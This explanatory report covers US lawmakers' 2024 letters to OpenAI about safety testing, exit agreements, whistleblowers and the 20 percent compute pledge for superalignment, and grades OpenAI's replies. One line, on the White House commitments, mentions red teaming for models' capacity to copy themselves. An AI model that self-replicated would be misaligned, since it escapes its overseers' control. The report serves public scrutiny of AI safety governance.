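# US lawmakers' 2024 inquiries into OpenAI and what came of them

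## What happened at OpenAI that led Congress to ask questions?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In July and August 2024, eight members of Congress sent it three letters of inquiry asking whether it was keeping its promises on safety, what it made departing employees sign, and how much computing power it was giving to safety research. A company may decline to answer such letters unless a committee follows up with a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents. In September, a Senate subcommittee heard former insiders testify under oath.

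The first letter came after about ten weeks of resignations, staff complaints and press reports. Those reports mattered in Washington because OpenAI had given assurances there the year before, some under oath.

### The assurances of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series meant to write the rules for AI. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", improved the model's behaviour and set up monitoring. He said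 the evaluations of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, had taken more than six months and included tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.

Altman also told the senators that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, and he suggested that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. When Blumenthal asked about independent laboratories that would grade AI products, Altman called it a great idea. Another witness, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, said that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He reminded the subcommittee that OpenAI had promised at its founding to work without needing a financial return, and had since come to depend largely on Microsoft.

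Two more promises followed in July. On 5 July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the company's Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI explained that existing training methods relied on people judging what a model did, and that people would not be able to judge such systems reliably. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) to scale up its work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It also made the 20 percent pledge, a promise to dedicate a fifth of the compute it had secured to date to superintelligence alignment.

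On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, OpenAI among them, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). There were eight, and the full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The ones that came up again in 2024 concerned testing, security and openness:

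- The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks and the capacity of models to copy themselves.
- They promised safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders for their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.
- They promised to publish a report with each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had carried out.

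The remaining commitments covered information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments were real but loosely defined. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. They set no minimum time for testing and named nobody to judge whether a company had tested enough. The White House called them "only a first step" and wrote that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. OpenAI republished the list on its site, where Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, presented the commitments as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Congress passed no such law in the following year. To judge whether OpenAI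 was keeping its word, outsiders therefore had to rely on what the company published and what its employees were willing and able to reveal.

### The departures of May 2024

Conflict inside OpenAI had already become public in November 2023, when the board of its nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He soon returned as chief executive, and by March 2024 he was back on the board and three of the four directors who had voted against him were gone. Disagreement over safety continued after his return, and Sutskever seemed to disappear from view, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

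OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. The next day, Sutskever and Leike both announced that they were leaving. Fortune (2024) asked whether the safety team was gradually emptying out, because OpenAI had reportedly already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. Aschenbrenner had contributed to the post that launched the Superalignment team.

The team's two leaders described the company very differently as they left. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote on 17 May that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", he added. A commentary in Lawfare quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing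 against the wind" and "struggling for compute".

Leike's statement is the best single piece of evidence from that month, because he spoke under his own name, within days of leaving, about a team he had run. But he described a general drift and did not say how much compute his team had lacked. On 21 May, half a dozen unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to the fifth of compute it had been promised.

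Bloomberg reported the end of the team on the day of Leike's statement. OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the group and was spreading its members across the company, according to an Associated Press story in the Manila Bulletin, *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'* (2024). The Lawfare commentary concluded that OpenAI no longer seemed to be taking catastrophic risk seriously. The reorganisation alone does not show that, because OpenAI had written from the start that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem. However, Leike's complaint was about priorities and resources, and moving his former colleagues to other teams did not address it.

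On 18 May, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a joint reply. They conceded that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Quartz also quoted them on the need to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model".

OpenAI took more concrete steps within ten days. On 21 May, during an international AI summit in Seoul, it published ten safety practices that it said it was already following. The first was internal and external testing before release, in line with the voluntary commitments and its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks. Then it announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions across all its projects. Altman was to lead the committee, and Fortune (2024) noted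 that he had dismantled the previous safety team only weeks before. Both steps came about two months before the first congressional letter, so the letters cannot have caused them.

The resignations continued through the summer. In late August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the departures had decimated the staff who worked on keeping a future general AI from causing catastrophe. Kokotajlo was by then a public critic of the company, but anyone could check the names of those who had left.

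### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Part of the reason so few of these people had spoken earlier emerged on 17 May, when the news site Vox began reporting on the exit agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The agreements included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. People who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at risk.

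This allegation depended less on the word of unnamed insiders than any other that spring, because the terms were in OpenAI's own contracts. The company quickly backed down, and by 23 May CNBC was reporting on an internal memo that released former employees from the clauses.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa summarized their central demand as a request that AI companies exempt employees from non-disclosure agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about safety risks (Grassley 2024). The signatories were mainly objecting to restrictions on what they could say, and their demand for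 the freedom to make allegations did not prove any.

The same day, the New York Times published a story about the insiders that included a specific incident. In 2022, Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India, in a new version of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described the incident in their letter to Altman of 8 August 2024. They wrote that Microsoft at first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee's account and questions from the press.

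The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, and they were largely right. The United States has no single federal whistleblower statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Laws for private-sector workers generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. An engineer who believed that a company had released a model after too little testing usually could not point to a broken law, because the promises to test were voluntary. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger law, argue that an employee with a reasonable fear for public safety should not have to find a statutory violation before telling the government.

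### The reports of July 2024

On 1 July, whistleblowers from OpenAI wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, about a complaint they had filed there. They alleged "systemic violations", claiming that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Because the complaint relied on securities law, they did not need to prove that any AI model was dangerous. The Washington Post broke the news on 13 July and published their letter. The whistleblowers remained anonymous, and the complaint alone does not prove their claims. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company had already "made important changes to our departure process" to remove non-disparagement terms. Her response addressed limits on criticising the company more directly than limits on reporting to regulators.

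On 4 July, The New York Times reported a hack of OpenAI that the company had not disclosed to the public. The report related to one of the White House commitments, which was to protect unreleased model weights. That commitment applied only to the weights of models more powerful than those at the 2023 frontier, so it would not have covered a theft of messages or research notes, for example. Lawmakers were more concerned about whether a foreign adversary could steal a model and whether employees had raised such concerns internally.

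The report most relevant to OpenAI's promises appeared in the Post on 12 July. It concerned GPT-4o, the model launched the day before Sutskever and Leike announced their exits. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing to meet a May launch date the company had set for itself. According to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024), which draws on the Post's reporting, the leadership went ahead despite staff concerns about the timetable, and the rush undermined the company's pledge to the White House. A former employee spoke more generally of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

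The launch date is a matter of record, but the claim that testers were pressured rests on the word of staff, and Grassley, who relied on the story in his letter, named none of them. OpenAI has cited the system card for GPT-4o, a public report on the model's capabilities and risks. In a later update on its safety practices, the company described the card as giving "comprehensive details" of the safety work done before release, including external red teaming. Both accounts can be true, because a system card can show that tests took place and what they found, but it does not settle whether the testers had enough time or whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

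It is also not clear that a hurried test broke the White House commitment, which required red teaming but did not specify how long it should last. The commitment covered only models "overall more powerful" than any on the market in July 2023, and whether GPT-4o qualified is debatable. Altman's testimony is more awkward for the company. He had cited six months of work on GPT-4 to senators as an example of how OpenAI behaved, and a year later its own employees were describing a process compromised to meet a deadline.

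All three letters from lawmakers to OpenAI drew on journalism and published documents. Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote first, on 22 July 2024. Their letter opens by citing "recent reports", and its first footnote lists five: the Times on the insiders, Vox on the resignations, the Post on the SEC complaint, the Times on the hack and the Post on GPT-4o. The senators also cited Fortune's story about the missing compute. Grassley followed on 1 August, relying on the open letter and the two Post articles, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's staff and asked for records. Warren and Trahan wrote a week later and quoted Altman's 2023 testimony back to him. The lawmakers were asking OpenAI to confirm, deny or document what employees had already told reporters.

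### Timeline, May 2023 to September 2024

| Date | Event | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release | Senate Judiciary Committee, sworn testimony |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI founds the Superalignment team and makes the 20 percent pledge | OpenAI |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, make voluntary commitments | The White House; Fortune |
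| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who then returns | Goldman and Kahn |
| March 2024 | OpenAI opens an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff concerns | OpenAI's own account, cited by Warren and Trahan |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | OpenAI announcement |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike announce their departures | Fortune |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike criticises OpenAI's priorities; news breaks that the Superalignment team is gone; Vox begins its reports on exit agreements | Goldman and Kahn; Vox |
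| 18 May 2024 | Altman and Brockman reply to Leike | Axios |
| 21 May 2024 | Unnamed sources say the Superalignment team never got its compute; OpenAI lists ten safety practices | Fortune; OpenAI |
| 23 May 2024 | CNBC reports a memo releasing former staff from non-disparagement clauses | CNBC, cited by Warren and Trahan |
| Late May 2024 | OpenAI announces its Safety and Security Committee | Fortune |
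| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees publish "A Right to Warn" | Sayidali and colleagues |
| 1 July 2024 | Whistleblowers write to the SEC's chair about their complaint | Grassley |
| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reports an undisclosed hack | New York Times, cited by the five senators |
| 12 July 2024 | The Washington Post reports squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o | Grassley; ITPro Today |
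| 13 July 2024 | The Washington Post reports the SEC complaint | Grassley |
| 22 July 2024 | Schatz, Luján, Welch, Warner and King write to Altman; answers due 13 August | The five senators |
| 31 July 2024 | OpenAI answers the five senators in the Kwon letter, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon | Warren and Trahan |
| 1 August 2024 | Grassley writes to Altman; answers due 15 August | Grassley |
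| 8 August 2024 | Warren and Trahan write to Altman; answers due 22 August | Warren and Trahan |
| 26 August 2024 | Fortune reports further departures of safety researchers | Fortune |
| 17 September 2024 | A Senate Judiciary subcommittee hears former insiders under oath | Senate hearing |

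## What did the lawmakers ask, and how much did OpenAI answer?

Eight members of Congress wrote to Altman within eighteen days. The first five asked him twelve broad questions and received a written reply, the Kwon letter, nine days later. It answered two of the questions and parts of six others. Nobody has quoted an answer to the other four.

### The three letters

Schatz signed the letter of 22 July with Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine. King is an independent and the others are Democrats. The senators gave OpenAI until 13 August to answer. They treated the company's internal practices as a matter of national security because OpenAI was working with government and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

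The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20 percent computing power pledge and stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses. They also wanted it to drop any other term in its employment contracts that could punish critics, such as one barring them from a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity can cash out. In the sixth question, they asked whether OpenAI itself followed its code of conduct for suppliers, which required them to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a channel for complaints. Other questions covered outside testing before release and the misuse OpenAI had seen after release. Finally, the senators requested documents showing how the company planned to meet its commitments to the White House.

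Nine of the senators' twelve questions open with a yes-or-no question. The exceptions are question 5, on protection against theft, question 10, on monitoring after release, and question 12, on documents. The senators added follow-ups to several of the nine, but a company could still easily give reassuring answers that disclosed little.

Chuck Grassley's letter of 1 August was shorter and harder to satisfy with assurances. His staff had already asked for records by phone, on 19 and 29 July. Grassley now put three questions in writing, due on 15 August:

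- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI permitted each disclosure?
- How many SEC investigations had the company faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

The second of these concerned the central claim in the SEC complaint. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities. If so, there might be a record of their requests. A long list of refusals would have been damaging, but a count of zero would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

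Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, both of Massachusetts, wrote on 8 August and asked for answers by 22 August. They had already seen the Kwon letter and built much of their own letter around it. Their five questions have nineteen lettered parts in total.

Warren and Trahan also raised Altman's personal investments, which the other letters had left out. Citing the Wall Street Journal, they wrote that his outside investments were worth at least $2.8 billion and that some of the companies did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit, whose share price rose by about a tenth when OpenAI agreed to use its content for training, adding $69 million to the value of his stake. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip start-up, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. They argued that such deals could strengthen his incentive to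 release products quickly, whatever the safety concerns. Their evidence shows a possible conflict of interest over who gets OpenAI's contracts. The link to hurried releases is weaker, because a founder with no outside investments could still want to beat his competitors to market.

### What force did the letters have?

Since only a subpoena could have compelled OpenAI to answer, what matters legally is whether the members who wrote were acting for a committee.

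Each of the five senators signed the July letter simply as "United States Senator", although two of them chaired committees that summer. Schatz chaired Indian Affairs, and Warner chaired Intelligence, whose members had an obvious interest in whether a foreign power could steal an AI model. Schatz's seat on the Senate Commerce Committee was more relevant than his chairmanship, and Senator Schatz's office (2024) described him as a senior member of that committee. Its chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, did not sign.

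Grassley was the only one of the eight to use a committee title. Warren signed as a senator and Trahan as a "Member of Congress". Grassley signed as Ranking Member of the Committee on the Budget, its most senior member from the minority party, and listed a member of his committee staff as the contact. The title gave the letter some weight but did not give him the power to issue a subpoena. The Budget Committee deals with federal spending, which had little to do with OpenAI's employment contracts.

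The lawmakers questioning OpenAI did not hold the power to issue subpoenas. Senate committee chairs usually need the ranking minority member's agreement to authorise one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. Under such rules, a ranking member can hold up or support a subpoena but cannot issue one alone. Most House committees leave the decision to the chair. Trahan, a Democrat, sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee while Republicans controlled the House. The committee's chair held the subpoena power but had to notify the ranking member, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 118th Congress* (2023), a law firm's guide to the rules then in force.

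OpenAI risked no penalty for contempt by answering the lawmakers' letters briefly, late or not at all, because a letter of inquiry, unlike a subpoena, is not enforceable. Defying a subpoena can amount to contempt of Congress. In a criminal case, the committee votes to report the refusal, the full House or Senate votes on it, and the presiding officer sends the matter to the federal prosecutor in Washington, who in practice decides whether to bring charges. A conviction carries between one month and a year in jail. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply, and a company that still refuses is then defying a judge's order. Both routes are slow, and the criminal one depends on a prosecutor who works for the executive branch.

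Lying in a reply may be a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which prohibits deliberately lying to the government about something that matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Lying to Congress* explains that the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard* that the section did not apply to the courts, and that most lower courts concluded from this that it did not cover Congress either. Congress restored part of that coverage in 1996.

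*104th Congress Public Law 292* now applies the offence to legislative business in only two situations. The first is administrative matters, such as claims for payment, procurement and documents that the law requires someone to submit. The second is "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, in line with the chamber's rules. A House report on the bill explains the limits as an exemption for communications that are neither administrative filings nor part of a duly authorised investigation. The law mentions "personnel or employment practices" in a list of Congress's own administrative business, so the phrase does not cover a private company's employment contracts.

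Under that wording, the Kwon letter probably fell outside section 1001, because it answered five senators who had written in their own names and cited no committee authority. A prosecutor might argue that a senator's personal office is an "office of the Congress", but would still have to show that the office was conducting an authorised review under Senate rules. A reply to Grassley would have been a closer case, given his committee title and his stated purpose of "objective and independent oversight", but his letter mentions no investigation approved by the Budget Committee. Section 1001 punishes false answers but does not require anyone to answer.

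OpenAI still had reasons to be accurate. The Washington Post put the Kwon letter online, where former employees could read and contradict it, and a committee could later ask an OpenAI executive the same questions under oath. The company also had reasons to reply at all. Warren and Trahan wrote that they wanted the answers to judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary", and OpenAI was negotiating with a federal agency over access to its next model. This political pressure worked best on questions where OpenAI could give a good answer without giving up much.

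### The Kwon letter against the twelve questions

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July, almost two weeks before their deadline. He wrote that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

The assessment below is based on the passages of the Kwon letter that lawmakers, reporters and critics quoted or described, not its full text. This matters most for the questions with no known reply. Warren and Trahan cited pages 1, 2, 5 and 6, but the letter has at least two other pages, which could include an answer about security or monitoring.

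"Answered" means the known reply fully addresses what the senators asked, even if the answer was one they would not have liked. "Answered in part" means OpenAI addressed the subject but left out something they requested. "Not answered" means no quoted or reported passage addresses the question.

| No. | What the senators asked | What OpenAI is known to have replied | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will OpenAI honour the 20 percent pledge, and by what steps? | Yes, over several years, Bloomberg reported. No steps quoted. | Answered in part |
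| 2 | Will it confirm that it will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except in specific cases of a mutual agreement, according to Bloomberg. | Answered |
| 3 | Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. No commitment on tender offers. | Answered in part |
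| 4 | How can staff raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and what happens next? | Through an anonymous Integrity Line and other channels, as Warren and Trahan quote. Nothing quoted on what happens next. | Answered in part |
| 4a | Have employees raised concerns about its cybersecurity? | No known reply. | Not answered |
| 5 | How does it protect models and research from theft? | No known reply. | Not answered |
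| 6 | Does it follow the whistleblower rules it sets for suppliers, and to whom do its channels report? | Its handbook bans retaliation, as Warren and Trahan quote. Nothing quoted on who receives reports. | Answered in part |
| 7 | Does it let independent experts test systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 external experts on the risks of GPT-4o, according to the Washington Post's report. | Answered |
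| 8 | Will it involve independent experts in testing and in governance, for example on its safety committee? | It cited the new Safety and Security Committee, which was reviewing its processes, Bloomberg reported. Nothing quoted on independent members. | Answered in part |
| 9 | Will it commit to giving government agencies its next model for testing before release? | It was "moving towards an agreement" on early access, as Warren and Trahan quote. | Answered in part |
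| 10 | How does it monitor released models, and what misuse has it found? | No known reply. | Not answered |
| 11 | Will it publish retrospective assessments of released models? | No known reply. | Not answered |
| 12 | Can it document how it will meet its White House commitments? | No report of any documents. | Not answered |

The questions with no known reply include all three that could not be answered with a yes or no (5, 10 and 12). In its partial answers, OpenAI confirmed that it had a policy, channel or committee but did not answer the follow-up question about how it worked. For instance, OpenAI said it would keep the 20 percent pledge, which it described as covering safety work across the company, but gave no known account of how it was carrying out the pledge.

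The answers to the two questions graded as answered also have limits. OpenAI was open about its exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which each side promises not to criticise the other, but no report gives the number of people who had signed one. The Washington Post's story, which ran in the Press Herald as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), puts the number of outside experts involved in testing at more than 100. That is a substantial number, and it fairly answers the question of whether such testing happened. But the question was prompted by a complaint that OpenAI had rushed the work, and the number of experts doesn't show how long they had or what OpenAI did with their findings.

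Some gaps in OpenAI's answers have an innocent explanation. In question 5 of their public letter, the senators asked for a detailed description of the company's security, and answering publicly could have helped people trying to break in. OpenAI could have offered a private briefing instead, but no source records whether it did. Security concerns don't explain the gap on question 11, where the senators asked only whether the company planned to publish assessments of models already in use.

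### Did OpenAI avoid the questions that mattered most?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, called OpenAI's reply frustrating within days. He complained that the company had ignored all the important questions and instead boasted about loosely related safety work. He considered the most important questions to be 3, on contract terms that could penalise critics, 4a, on employees' worries about cybersecurity, and 9, on government testing, and thought question 6 might belong with them.

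His case is strongest on question 4a. The senators had asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity, less than three weeks after the New York Times reported the undisclosed hack. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from a yes or a no, but the senators would have learned a good deal, since a company whose staff had warned it before or after a breach has to explain what it did about the warnings. OpenAI had little to lose from a truthful no, which makes its apparent silence more noticeable but does not prove that the truthful answer was yes. Lawyers often advise against any statement about what employees have or have not reported, because one forgotten email could make it false.

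Stein-Perlman was right that OpenAI's answer to question 3 left a gap, though it did address part of the subject. The senators had asked about tender offers because they anticipated that OpenAI might let former employees keep their equity but stop them from selling it. OpenAI's reply dealt with cancelled equity, the better-known problem. The omission puzzled Stein-Perlman because he doubted OpenAI would gain anything by excluding critics from a sale, given how bad it would look. Even so, an employee deciding whether to speak up would have wanted a written promise not to exclude them.

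His judgement needs the most qualification on Question 9, because OpenAI did reply to it. Kwon wrote that the company was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body set up to test advanced AI models, to provide early access to its next model. Altman repeated this in a public post, which Bloomberg quoted. His announcement makes it unlikely that OpenAI wanted to dodge the subject, and the statement gave the senators something specific to check in the following months.

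The senators had asked whether OpenAI would commit to government testing, review, analysis and assessment before deployment. OpenAI was still negotiating early access with the US AI Safety Institute and could leave the talks. "Early access" might also mean several weeks with a finished model or a few days with an incomplete one. Altman wrote that the purpose was to "push forward the science of AI evaluations", which is a research aim and falls short of submitting a product for inspection. OpenAI therefore answered the question only in part, disclosing a real step without making the commitment. It has since described joint security testing with the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the 2024 talks did have substance.

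Stein-Perlman's list also omits question 12, which belongs there as much as any other question. The White House commitments named nobody to check them, so documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet them would have let outsiders compare those plans with what the company did at its next launch. A promise about early access or tender offers would also have been valuable, but it would have been another promise from a company whose earlier promises had led to the inquiry.

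### How Warren and Trahan used the reply

Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to substantiate the assurances in the Kwon letter. Their letter is the best evidence of what the first exchange achieved, because they could not have written much of it without Kwon's reply.

Warren and Trahan began with the Integrity Line, which, according to Kwon, OpenAI introduced in March 2024 so that staff could raise concerns anonymously, including concerns about AI safety. They asked how the company had told employees about the line, how many reports had come in, how many of those had reached the board, how each case had ended, and whether anyone who used the line had been punished. Very few reports, at a company whose staff were taking their worries to newspapers, would have suggested that people did not know about the line or did not trust it. Many reports with none passed to the board would have suggested that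 managers were settling safety disputes among themselves. These figures would not have been conclusive, but they would have been more useful than knowing only that the hotline existed.

Even the line's start date is uncertain. In a public statement about its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) dated it to April 2024. The difference is small, and both dates fall before Leike's resignation and the first letter from Congress, so OpenAI did not create the line in response to the senators.

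Warren and Trahan next asked whether the employee handbook or employees' contracts governed if the two conflicted. According to Kwon, the handbook banned retaliation and made clear that employees could report to any government agency. But in their letter to the SEC, the whistleblowers had alleged that the contracts contained non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

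This may be the best question in any of the three letters. A company can normally rewrite its handbook when it likes, whereas a signed contract binds the employee until the company releases her. An engineer whose handbook allowed her to go to the SEC, but whose contract required permission first, would have been unwise to rely on the handbook without legal advice. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 gave her some protection in either case, since it forbids anyone to impede a report of possible securities violations. But few employees know that rule, and even an unenforceable clause can frighten people into silence. OpenAI could have removed much of that fear by replying that the handbook always prevailed.

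They applied the same method to other parts of the reply:

- Kwon had written that OpenAI told staff in May and July that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions. They asked for both messages and for the revised documents.
- He had mentioned a Deployment Safety Board that would approve the release of models above "a certain capability threshold". They asked what the threshold was and how the board reached its decisions.
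- He had mentioned the coming agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. They asked whether it would give the institute the authority to delay or stop a release.

The last of these went well beyond what the five senators had sought. In Question 9, the senators asked about letting the government look at a model, while Warren and Trahan asked whether the government could then act on what it found. Nothing in the quoted parts of the Kwon letter suggests that OpenAI was offering that power.

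They also asked for an account of every time a product had bypassed safety review, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They based these requests on the test of GPT-4 in India and on reports that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI disputed the reports about GPT-4o. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had told the Washington Post, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". A flowchart would have helped to settle the argument by showing whether anyone responsible for safety could have postponed the launch.

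Warren and Trahan's letter asked for too much. They demanded handbooks going back to January 2022, internal messages, and details of any investigations into Altman's finances, all within two weeks, and they had no means of enforcing the request. It had been easy for OpenAI to tell five senators that it had a hotline, but giving Warren and Trahan a count of the complaints would have carried legal and commercial risks, and the company faced no penalty for declining.

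### Were the later letters answered?

No published reply from OpenAI to Grassley, or to Warren and Trahan, has come to light, but the company may have replied privately. Companies often answer congressional offices this way, and neither side has to publish the correspondence. The Kwon letter became public because a newspaper posted it.

Slightly more is known about how OpenAI responded to Grassley. When his letter came out, his spokesperson Clare Slattery said that OpenAI had not yet provided the employment documents his staff had requested in July, according to the Press Herald. The letter's deadline was still two weeks away. OpenAI did respond through the press. Bourgeois said that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and updated its documents since. Altman made a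 similar statement on X the same day.

Those statements addressed the first part of Grassley's first question, whether OpenAI had changed the language of its agreements. They did not include the copies of the new versions he had requested, the number of employees who had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, or the number of SEC investigations. A year later, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from Grassley's office promoting his bill, mentioned the letter in a background note but not a reply. His staff might have left one out for brevity, or because it arrived in confidence.

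OpenAI eventually made one of the unanswered points clearer, though not in a letter to Congress. The five senators had asked whom its reporting channels answered to, and Warren and Trahan had asked how many reports reached the board. In its January 2026 statement, OpenAI said that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that "certain issues" may also go to the board's audit committee. It did not say how many reports had gone to the committee.

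## Did OpenAI keep its pledge of computing power for safety research?

No public figures show whether OpenAI kept its 20 percent pledge. Insiders gave Fortune good evidence that the Superalignment team received far less compute than it expected, but a shortage on one team does not prove that the company broke its promise. OpenAI worded the pledge so loosely that it may have until July 2027 to honour it, and the promised compute becomes a smaller share of the company's total as its computing power grows.

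### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement of 5 July 2023. In the opening lines, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating the compute "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The wording leaves unclear how much compute OpenAI owed, what research could count towards the total, and when the researchers would get the compute.

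"Secured to date" most naturally refers to the compute that OpenAI owned or had under contract that July. On that reading, the company had promised a fixed amount, however many chips it bought later. The Decoder, an AI news site, read the pledge this way, describing it as "20% of today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which sounds like a share that would grow with the company.

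The pledge's purpose, superintelligence alignment, is clearer. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on controlling AI much smarter than people, but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. Most people would also call those efforts safety work, so it matters whether OpenAI may count them toward the pledge.

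The four years end on 5 July 2027, but OpenAI published no schedule for providing the compute. It could have given researchers a steady supply or left nearly everything to the final months. The announcement's goal is a reason to reject late delivery, because compute that arrived at the end would have been of little use for solving the core technical problems within the same four years.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years.

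| Year of the pledge | Units OpenAI uses | Owed: 20 percent of the growing total | Owed: 20 percent of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly | Owed: the same amount, all at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 4,000 | 800 | 20 | 20 |

A pledge based on the growing total would require OpenAI to provide 800 units, 40 times as much as one based on the July 2023 amount. The fixed 20 units are 0.5% of all the computing power the company uses in the four years. If OpenAI waited until the last year, it could provide all 20 units by giving alignment researchers all its machines for less than three days.

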